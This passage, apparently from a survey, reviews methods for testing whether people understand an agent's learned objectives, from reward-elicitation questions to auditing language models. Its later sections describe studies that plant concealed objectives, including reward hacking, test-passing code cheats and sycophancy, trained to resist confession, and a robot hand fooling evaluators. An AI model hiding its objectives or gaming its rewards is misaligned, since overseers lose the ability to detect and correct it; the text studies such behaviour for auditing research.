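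This calculation assumes that people always draw the route their weights imply. If they slip one time in five, the last question yields only 0.28 bits instead of 1. A question that divides the candidates perfectly can therefore yield little information if it is hard to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the best questions as ones whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. In a test of reward understanding, this favours small, uncluttered maps over large ones that pose the same trade-off.

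Programs can choose such questions while a person is answering. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants saw three trajectories that scored well under a reward function chosen by the researchers. For each of two tasks, they then answered ten questions about which trajectory was preferable, and the program updated its estimate after every answer. The robot was meant to learn the reward function, but participants' answers must also have depended on how much they had understood from the three examples.

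The questions can influence people's beliefs. In the online studies for *Here's What I've Learned*, 50 people could tell from a robot's questions alone what it did and didn't know. Someone who sees three maps in a row with a charging station may likewise conclude that recharging matters, even if they hadn't thought so before.

### A short exam

Estimating what a person believes takes more questions than checking whether they are right. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) designed a test that checks whether a robot is right, and compared it to a driving test. A robot passes if its answers show that whatever it rates best is also best under the human's reward function.

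To write the exam, a program lists every comparison implied by the human's reward function, such as "the clean route is better than the muddy one on this map". Each comparison puts a condition on the reward function's weights. The program removes conditions that follow from the others and turns the rest into questions. In one example, a robot has to reach a green square on an island. It earns 50 points for green and loses 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square, which stands for water. Two questions are enough, one to check that the robot would rather reach the green square than cross more white ones, and one to check that it prefers white squares to blue.

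Brown and colleagues mention that a robot might use the same method to assess a human. If the delivery robot only ever chooses between crossing one patch of mud and taking a detour of two or four steps, one question about each detour is enough. If the maps can also have three patches and an eight-step detour, the exam needs a question about that choice too. A correct answer to it shows that avoiding a patch of mud is worth at least 2.7 steps to the owner, so the two-step question is no longer necessary.

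This exam's conditions are stricter than those defining a behaviour equivalence class. Someone who thinks mud is exactly as bad as two steps would find both routes on the first map equally good, and might draw the right one by chance. The class includes that person's weights and those of someone who thinks nothing matters. Brown and colleagues therefore require the right answer to be strictly better than the wrong one. People would have to state a preference, or say they have none, instead of just drawing a route.

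A robot that passes the exam is guaranteed to behave correctly only if it is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function built from the same features as the human's. In a driving simulation with an artificial human, the best exams classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot, an exam built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate, but those people didn't take the exam themselves. A person taking it could fail through a slip or pass by copying what they had seen, and one question per condition isn't enough to detect either. Repeating each question on a different-looking map would help.

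### Inferring beliefs from how people play

People also reveal their beliefs when they do a task themselves, without any test. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents a method for a robot that knows the reward function and works with someone who may not. The method assumes that the person plans well, so a poor move implies that they don't know part of the reward function.

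The program makes a version of the reward function for every combination of parts the person might know, and works out how someone would act under each. It then checks which version makes the person's actual moves most probable. For example, if a grid has a reward of 10 in one corner and 100 in another, a person who heads for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100. The program then looks for the single missing part that would improve the person's play most, and tells them about it if interrupting is worthwhile.

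Tabrez and colleagues tested the method on 26 people, who each filled in a six-by-six grid of coloured blocks together with a robot. No row could repeat a colour, and no two blocks of the same colour could touch. The robot warned people when they were about to place a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish. It told ten people only that the move would lead to failure, and told another ten which rule it would break as well. Eight games in the first group ended in failure because the person placed the block anyway, compared with two in the second. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

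This is good evidence that giving reasons helps, but weaker evidence that the robot had found what people were missing. Participants had already learned both rules and shown that they understood them by solving short puzzles. Many of their mistakes were probably failures to look ahead, which the method assumes people don't make. Naming the rule could still help, because it showed them where to look. Several people in the first group didn't trust the warning. One wrote that the robot "did not give details regarding the wrong step".

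The method also represents only some of the mistakes people can make. In Tabrez and colleagues' version, a person either knows a part of the reward function or doesn't. An owner who thinks the mud weight is −1.5 and one who has never noticed mud both take the muddy route on the two-step map, so the program would treat both as not knowing about mud. It also can't represent someone who imagines a reward that doesn't exist, such as points for turning left. The number of possible versions of the reward function doubles with each added part, from 8 for three parts to 1,024 for ten.

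### Estimates in both directions

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied a game in which a player sends three robot scouts across an unknown map. Only the player knows the weights of the mission's four goals: saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts propose routes, the player accepts or rejects each one, and the scouts revise their estimate of the weights. Every two rounds, the player also sets four sliders to show what they think the scouts' current estimate is. The researchers used these settings only for their analysis.

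The scouts take an accepted route as a sign that it serves the player's goals. They also assume the player is trying to teach them, and so picks the combination of answers that will bring their estimate of those goals closest to the truth. They propose the route they currently consider best rather than the one with the highest information gain. Yuan and colleagues argue that the most informative proposals are usually those the scouts are least sure about, so making them would cause the scouts to seem unreliable and hide what they have learned. When the scouts propose their best routes instead, a player whose mission values bombs can see if all three are ignoring them and correct the mistake.

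The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a sentence on each proposal's main benefit, and the third saw a fuller explanation that included its costs and how the scouts' values were changing. The researchers scored rankings of the goals with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau between the scouts' estimates and the true values was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations went to the players, so the scouts must have learned more because the players gave them better feedback.

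Players who saw only proposals got no better at estimating the scouts' values during the game (p = 0.776), but both groups who saw explanations improved. Accuracy levelled off halfway through the game for players with full explanations and three quarters of the way through for those with brief ones. In the second half, players with full explanations were more accurate than either other group.

Part of this advantage may not come from inferring what the scouts believed. Players knew the true values, so they could assume that the scouts had learned them and set the sliders accordingly. That strategy would score 0.5 where the scouts had learned well and 0.2 where they hadn't. It explains less of the gap between full and brief explanations, because the scouts' accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups. But full explanations also described the scouts' priorities, so players could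 have been repeating what they had just read. Researchers could separate these possibilities by analysing only the moments when the scouts were wrong and their explanation didn't mention the mistake.

### When people don't reason as the model assumes

All these methods need a model of how beliefs lead to answers, and a wrong model gives a wrong estimate. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot draws the muddy route on the map where avoiding the mud takes two extra steps. Someone using the exam's logic would infer that the owner thinks mud is no worse than two extra steps, while someone using Tabrez's method would infer that the owner doesn't know mud matters. But if the owner was copying the last demonstration, the route reveals nothing about what they believe the weights are, and if they miscounted the steps, they may know all three weights.

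People often reason roughly as Lee's programs assume. When Narayan asked 25 people to explain their answers, 15 mainly discussed the costs and benefits of features. One wrote, "[I'm] testing my theory of green's value". Of the remaining ten, four mostly restated the task, three described how confused or confident they felt, two copied earlier examples and one fitted no category. For these ten, a program that infers weights from routes may produce precise figures for beliefs they don't have.

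The 2021 study by Lee and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that people infer weights exactly. If they did, the demonstrations that left the smallest area should have taught them the most. People who saw these demonstrations drew the best route on 61% of the maps, compared with 67% for people who saw the demonstrations that were least informative under the model. The difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. People also rated the demonstrations that were most informative under the model as the least informative.

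Yuan and colleagues had assigned each player's values, so they could check the scouts' estimates against them. The studies by Lee and by Tabrez had no comparable record of what participants believed, and measured only whether people did better after the teaching or the warning. To provide one, people could use sliders like Yuan's every few maps to report the weights they thought the robot had. The researcher would compare these with the program's estimate and, if the two disagreed, use the next few routes to test which predicted the person better.

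## Testing whether people can correct the agent

Someone who knows what an agent is optimising should be able to use that knowledge when the agent goes wrong. Researchers test this by asking people to change the situation so that the agent acts differently, find the cause of a failure, demonstrate what a robot has misunderstood, or choose a better reward function. They usually score the result of the correction instead of asking people what they believe. But a correction can also succeed because the explanation revealed the answer, or because the learning program works well with whatever input people give it.

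### Changing the situation

According to Gyevnar and Towers, a test can ask people to find either any change to the situation that would alter the agent's action or a change that would lead to a particular action. People can choose from a list of altered situations or edit the scene themselves. In the grid world with soldiers and skeletons, for example, moving the villager three squares closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. Editing makes lucky guesses less likely, but people can keep trying changes until one works, so it makes sense to score only their first attempt.

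Editing a scene can also show more precisely what someone means. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table and changes its posture, so it's unclear which change the person wanted. In the paper's method, the robot's motion stays fixed and the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop's position must be what the person objected to.

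In one simulated test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. None of the learning programs could infer this from corrections to the arm, but one learned roughly the right feature from edits to the scene. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study.

Their method teaches a robot what a person wants, but researchers could use the same format to test what a person knows about a robot. They could show people the delivery robot driving through mud and ask them to rearrange the map until the robot would drive around the mud. A planning program could check each answer.

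### Finding out why an agent failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people why an agent had failed to make coffee. The agent operated in a version of the game Crafter where recipes used ingredients such as lava, so that common sense wouldn't help. The researchers trained agents in an unchanging world, then moved, blocked or removed one object and recorded what went wrong.

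The explanations came from a world model, a program that predicts what will happen after an action. Singh and colleagues added a second model that works backwards. It takes the action the agent should have taken and that action's result, and generates a picture of how the world would have had to look beforehand for the agent to choose that action.

All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot. Participants gave the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

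| Change to the world | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All of these differences were significant, and both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure. The pictures clearly helped people find the change, but it is less clear that people learned how the agent makes decisions. The agent had only encountered the original world, so a picture of what it expected looked much like that world, and participants could look for the change by comparing the two images.

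A third group could see ordinary screenshots of the original world instead. If this group did equally well, the benefit would come from comparing images rather than from anything particular to the agent. Singh and colleagues also suggest that people could use what they learn to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

The test also has little to do with the reward function. The researchers deliberately made these agents brittle, and the agents failed because they had adapted too closely to one layout. A participant who knew what the agent was rewarded for would still have had to find the missing object. The scores are therefore closer to measuring how well participants understood the agent's policy.

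Outside a study, engineers have to search for the evidence themselves, without anyone selecting helpful snapshots for them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for searching clips of an agent's behaviour. Users specify how a clip should start and end and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, they might ask for clips in which a car starts in the top lane behind another car and finishes in the bottom lane. In pilot studies, when people made requests in their own words, the requests were often too ambiguous for the program. A diagnosis test that includes searching would therefore also measure how well people can turn a suspicion into a precise query.

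### Demonstrating what a robot got wrong

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied corrections to a robot arm learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The robot had to learn from demonstrations how to weight the four features of its reward function: how upright the mug was, how close it stayed to the table, and its distances from a laptop and from people.

Suppose someone's demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues' program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation expected when people pay attention to the feature and when they don't. The robot then names any feature that people seem to have neglected and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

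The program also treats the old and new demonstrations differently. It assumes that

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the total of a feature over the trajectory, θ is its weight, and β is how consistently the person attended to it. When β is close to zero, the demonstration provides almost no evidence about that feature's weight. The program gives the neglected feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

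Twelve people taught the real robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried the mug based on what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Under each condition, people gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned about distance from people and three for one that had not learned about distance from the laptop. The researchers told everyone all four objectives in advance, and the robot always named the right feature in the third condition.

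To score the demonstrations, the researchers combined each set of three with a fixed set of earlier ones and learned a reward function from them. They selected the trajectories this function rated highest and evaluated them under the true reward function. The score is the change in that result, as a fraction of the range of true rewards across the test trajectories. It averaged +0.021 with explanations, −0.018 without guidance and −0.016 after people had watched the robot (p < 0.001 for both comparisons with explanations).

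However, the program used the β adjustment only for the demonstrations that followed an explanation. In the other two conditions, it had no information about what people were attending to. When the researchers removed the adjustment, the demonstrations given after an explanation scored −0.017, almost the same as the others. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), although demonstrations given after an explanation still tended to score better.

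So most of the measured advantage came from how the program interpreted the demonstrations. This is a real benefit in practice, because a robot that asks about the laptop can interpret the answer as being about the laptop. But it is weak evidence that people gave better corrections.

The explanations led people to control the other features less carefully, as the instructions encouraged. On average, though, they kept the arm about the same distance from the laptop as people without guidance did (0.380 and 0.378 on the study's scale). Individual distances varied more, because "distance to the laptop" was ambiguous. Some people moved the arm as far away as they could, while others showed a safe working distance and kept the arm closer to the laptop than people in the other conditions did. Someone can therefore know what the robot is uncertain about and still give it a misleading demonstration.

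The condition in which people first watched the robot comes closest to testing whether they understood its reward, because they had to infer the fault from its behaviour. Their own reports suggest that they often picked the wrong feature. With explanations, people had almost nothing left to infer, because they knew all four objectives and had just heard which one was the problem.

Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

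### Answering the robot's questions

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature the first time may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, the same three researchers had people compare pairs of simulated trajectories instead. The study varied two kinds of help independently, and each of the 12 participants tried all four combinations.

One kind of help changed the program's starting beliefs, or prior. The informed prior kept what the program had learned about the other features from earlier demonstrations, but left the weight of the neglected feature unknown. Because the program chose the questions with the highest information gain, its questions then concentrated on that feature. The other was an explanation naming the neglected feature, with a request to focus on it when comparing trajectories.

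After ten questions, each kind of help on its own had led to a better reward function than neither (p = 0.003 for the prior and p = 0.001 for the explanation). Their benefits were about equal, and each increased the effect of the other (p = 0.002). The effects on people's ratings were different:

| Outcome | Effect of the informed prior | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward function | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
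| Ease of answering | Not significant (p = 0.166) | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding the purpose of the questions | Not significant (p = 0.382) | Higher (p = 0.026) |
| Feeling that questions covered what mattered | Not significant (p = 0.323) | Not significant (p = 0.113) |
| Workload | Not significant (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |

People's rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. The rating for understanding came from two statements, one about knowing what the robot was trying to learn from each question and one about whether the questions seemed random. It therefore measures whether people felt they knew why the robot was asking, which had just been explained to them, rather than whether they knew its reward function.

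The quality of the learned reward function would be a misleading measure of understanding. The informed prior, a change inside the program, improved the reward function without detectably changing how well people felt they understood the questions. Some of the improvement may have come from people's answers, because they also saw better questions. But someone who looked only at the learned reward functions could easily conclude that these participants understood the robot better.

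It is also hard to attribute the explanation's effect to people alone, because the method interprets their answers differently after an explanation. It assumes that they considered only the named feature, and it ignores the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first but hurt later. Answers based only on distance to the laptop don't show how to balance that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant noticed the same difficulty and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

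The researchers also made the fault easier for the program to find. A simulated person provided the original demonstrations, and the researchers told the program which feature that person had neglected.

### Accepting or rejecting an explanation of the reward

A person can also check a reward function by judging the agent's explanation of it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that has learned from drivers who stop for people walking dogs, but has never encountered a dog alone. Its experience fits a reward function that ignores dogs, one that rewards stopping only for people with dogs, one that rewards stopping for a person or a dog, and one that rewards stopping for any object, even a plastic bag.

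The car reports the size of the reward in a familiar situation and how much each feature contributed to it. A human tester accepts or rejects this explanation. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the tester can spot the fault before the car has to handle a dog by itself. After rejecting an explanation, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or compares the explanation with one from another candidate reward function. The program updates its estimate of the reward function and repeats the process until the tester accepts every explanation.

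If a reward function adds up weighted features, one complete set of correct contributions is enough to determine all the weights. Comparisons between explanations provide less information. In theory, each comparison between two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so four would eliminate about 94% of them, but in the experiments it took 64 to reach the best accuracy. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random in the way their calculation requires.

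The kind of explanation also matters. Saliency maps show how much a feature contributes but not whether the contribution is positive or negative. In the dog-walking task, they showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method using only simulated feedback, in five small environments with 60 random seeds, and report no human participants. They assume that the tester can reason about rewards and always gives correct feedback. The results therefore show that correct judgements can improve a reward function, but not that people can make those judgements.

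A researcher could give people a mixture of correct and faulty explanations and ask them which to accept. If eight out of ten were correct, someone who accepted all ten would score 80%, so the researcher should count missed faults and false alarms separately. People would also have to know the intended reward function. Otherwise, they might reject a faulty explanation because they misunderstood it, or accept it because they wanted the wrong thing.

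### Choosing a better reward function

Designers can correct an agent by changing its reward function directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to help them. It compares how a person ranks a set of trajectories with how a reward function ranks them, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

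P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. Like tau, the coefficient runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky trip has a 90% chance of ending safely and a 10% chance of a crash, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. The reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. They agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. A larger penalty for crashing fixes the disagreement:

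| Reward for a crash | Average value of the risky trip | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 (tied with staying parked) | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |

Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient on a small game in which an agent moves between food and water and can't eat when it is thirsty. The aim is to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw what they believed was an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They then chose between pairs of reward functions, and a choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better at the game.

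Participants chose correctly 65% of the time from the reward functions alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of how the rankings differed. With the functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. The coefficient also reduced their average workload rating from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

These results show that the coefficient is useful, but not that it helped people understand the reward functions. Participants could have picked the function with the higher coefficient without reading either function. The coefficient was also unusually reliable, because the "expert" ranking and the correct answers were both based on the time the agent spent without hunger. Giving some participants the coefficients without the functions would show how much reading the functions contributed.

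In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert, and participants saw 15 of the expert's comparisons between video clips. All participants could see the total reward for each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

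Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when they hadn't (p = 0.042). The groups were tiny, and the figures for the five people who hadn't seen it are consistent with one person's agents nearly always landing and the other four people's agents never landing.

The coefficient only summarised comparisons that everyone could already check by hand, so it probably helped by making trial and error easier. Participants with the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues then developed a version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly. In three simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, reward functions learned this way matched or outperformed those from a standard method. People still have to say which trajectory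 is better, but they don't have to understand the weights.

### When a correction is evidence of understanding

Suppose the delivery robot has learned a weight of −1 for mud instead of −3. On the map where avoiding the mud takes two extra steps, it drives straight through. The owner demonstrates the clean route, and the program learns that mud is at least as bad as two steps. The robot improves equally whether the owner noticed that it underestimates the penalty for mud or just showed the route they prefer.

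Each alternative explanation for a successful correction calls for its own control condition:

| Other reason for success | Control condition |
|---|---|
| The learning program does the work | Use the same program and settings in every condition, then repeat the analysis with different settings |
| The explanation states what to demonstrate | Tell another group to demonstrate that feature, without showing them the robot or mentioning what it has learned |
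| People would have demonstrated it anyway | Collect demonstrations from people who know the task but have never seen the robot |
| Trial and error finds the answer | Let a program make random changes, keep those that raise the score, and stop after as many attempts as people made |

Merker and colleagues used the first control in the analysis that applied the same adjustment in all three conditions. The second would also be useful in their study. If telling people to "keep well away from the laptop" produced demonstrations as good as the robot's explanation did, knowing that the robot was uncertain wouldn't have helped them.

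Researchers could also let people choose which situation to demonstrate. The owner might choose between a map with a muddy shortcut and one with a charging station a few steps off the route. If the robot is wrong only about mud, an owner who knows this should choose the first map, while one who is just demonstrating good routes has no reason to prefer it. By repeating the test several times with a different fault each time, and never naming the fault, researchers could tell whether people were finding the faults themselves.

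## Testing understanding of objectives that were learned

A designer who writes a reward function can check people's answers against it. When a neural network learns what to reward from human judgements, nobody has a list of the features it uses or the weight it gives each one, and a language model trained on its rewards may pursue a different objective. Researchers have therefore estimated these weights, given a model a known objective and asked investigators to find it, or asked people to predict a model's behaviour instead of its objective.

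### The missing answer key

To train a language model on human judgements, developers collect pairs of replies and ask people which they prefer. A neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. The reward model does the same job as the delivery robot's reward function, but its scores depend on millions or billions of parameters, none of which stands for anything as simple as mud.

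Researchers can still estimate weights from the scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied an open reward model that had learned from 160,800 pairs of dialogues about being helpful and harmless. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted an equation much like the robot's:

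score = effect of the prompt + sum of (weight × feature) + error

Each feature is again either 1 or 0. The estimated weight for harmlessness was 2.09, with scores running from about −8.5 to 6.2. The weight was −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model, which had not learned from these dialogues.

Estimates like these could serve as the answer key for a ranking test, but only for features the researchers thought to include. The key also depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and on the assumption that the features' effects simply add up.

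Using the human judgements as the answer key instead would change the correct answer for 26% of the pairs, because in those pairs the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. If a test asks which of two replies the reward model scores higher, someone who knows nothing about the model but always picks the reply people preferred would get 74% right. A score of 70% on these pairs would therefore be no evidence of understanding the model.

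The reward model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with people. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model also matched it, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither version did. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy entries in the data.

People can also misjudge what they are looking at. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it. In Lang and Forré's theory, an evaluator's feedback is

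feedback = sum of (how much of a feature they believe is present × how much they value it)

If evaluators value a grasp at 1 and wrongly believe they have seen one, they give feedback of 1, even though the behaviour was worth 0 to them. A reward model that learns from this feedback will reward hands that hide the ball. The description "It rewards grasping the ball" is then wrong about the reward model, although it matches what the evaluators wanted.

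Lang and Forré propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs, so that a learning program can attribute the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator thought they saw. They prove that this recovers the evaluator's values without ambiguity if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. The work is purely theoretical, and specifying what a real evaluator believes would be difficult.

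Even a perfect answer key for the reward model might not describe the objective that the language model trained on it has learned. In CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded for collecting coins learned to run to the right-hand end of the level.

### Planting an objective

Researchers can know the right answer in advance by training a model to have a chosen objective and hide it, then asking investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, which is known as reward hacking, and to conceal that this was its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model without knowing its objective found it. This is encouraging, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success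 rate of anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Such games are hard to repeat because investigators who have learned the answer can't play again. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues had AI agents investigate the same model instead of people. AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, again with only AI agents as investigators.

To build the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours appear in many conversations, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as opposing the regulation of AI or giving only praise to researchers from one company. For each behaviour, half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one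 of two methods. They also confirmed that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some results from 16 runs per model with each tool.

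| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

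The first three tools helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the investigator wrote its own prompts, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no more than with chat alone. Success also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

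Investigators often had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. A tool for reading the model's internal activity found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. In another case, transcript summaries clearly described a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigators mistook this for ordinary flattery.

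Without a list of candidate goals, the investigators had to think of the right hypothesis themselves. But they had ten guesses per run, so an agent that always listed flattery, self-promotion and a few other common faults would sometimes succeed without learning anything from the model. A group of agents that guessed without access to the model would show how often this happened, which comparing each tool with chat alone does not.

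The planted behaviours are also simpler than most objectives. An investigator who reports that a model flatters users has described its policy, but may not know what the model would give up to do so. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind can leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. However, much more capable agents than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available and might use the same tools better. None of these results shows how well people would do with these tools.

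### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

Researchers don't need to know a model's objectives to test whether people can predict its answers, because they can run the model to check the predictions. Language models also generate explanations of their answers, so researchers can test whether those explanations help people make better predictions. In a test of counterfactual simulatability, a person reads a model's answer to one question and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions, called counterfactuals.

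*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4. Asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, the model answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect it to answer yes about pork belly too, but it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong idea of how the model would answer a related question.

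Their main measure is simulation precision:

precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ counterfactuals that the explanation settles

An explanation settles a counterfactual question if a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation, using common knowledge if necessary. For example, "all birds can fly" implies that the model will say penguins can fly, but not whether it will say they can swim. Suppose a reader gets ten related questions, the explanation settles six of them, and the model answers five of the six as expected. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, because the four unsettled questions don't count. Generality is measured separately, as how varied the settled questions are, because an explanation could be precise about only a narrow set.

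The study used two tasks. In one, the model answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the other, which is close to what a reward model does, it chose which of two replies people would prefer. People made the predictions for the factual questions, and GPT-4 made them for the choices between replies.

| Model | Explanation | Precision, factual questions | Precision, choices between replies |
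|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Reasoning before the answer | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Justification after the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning before the answer | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | Justification after the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Precision can detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. It had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how convincing people found an explanation. Training models to produce explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable.

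Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so precision doesn't show how much a reader learned from one.

Free text is harder to test because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo break each of its explanations into small units, such as "include the key event". People then checked how many of these units appeared in the model's output for a new input. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo broke up the explanations correctly only 57% of the time for medical advice. But when the model was given its original explanation, its new output contained every unit, so the low share for medical advice probably does reflect a failure to do what it had described.

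The annotators in this study could see the output, so they didn't have to predict anything. The test shows whether a model's explanation is a reliable guide to its behaviour, but not whether people can use the explanation.

### Results on newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements about profiles from real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Readers then predicted each model's judgement of a similar profile that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. All the readers were language models. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

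normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of prediction error that an explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points. The explanations helped, but most of the errors remained. Some of these errors came from randomness in the models' answers. Even a reader who always predicted a model's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78% for one of the models checked and 91% for another.

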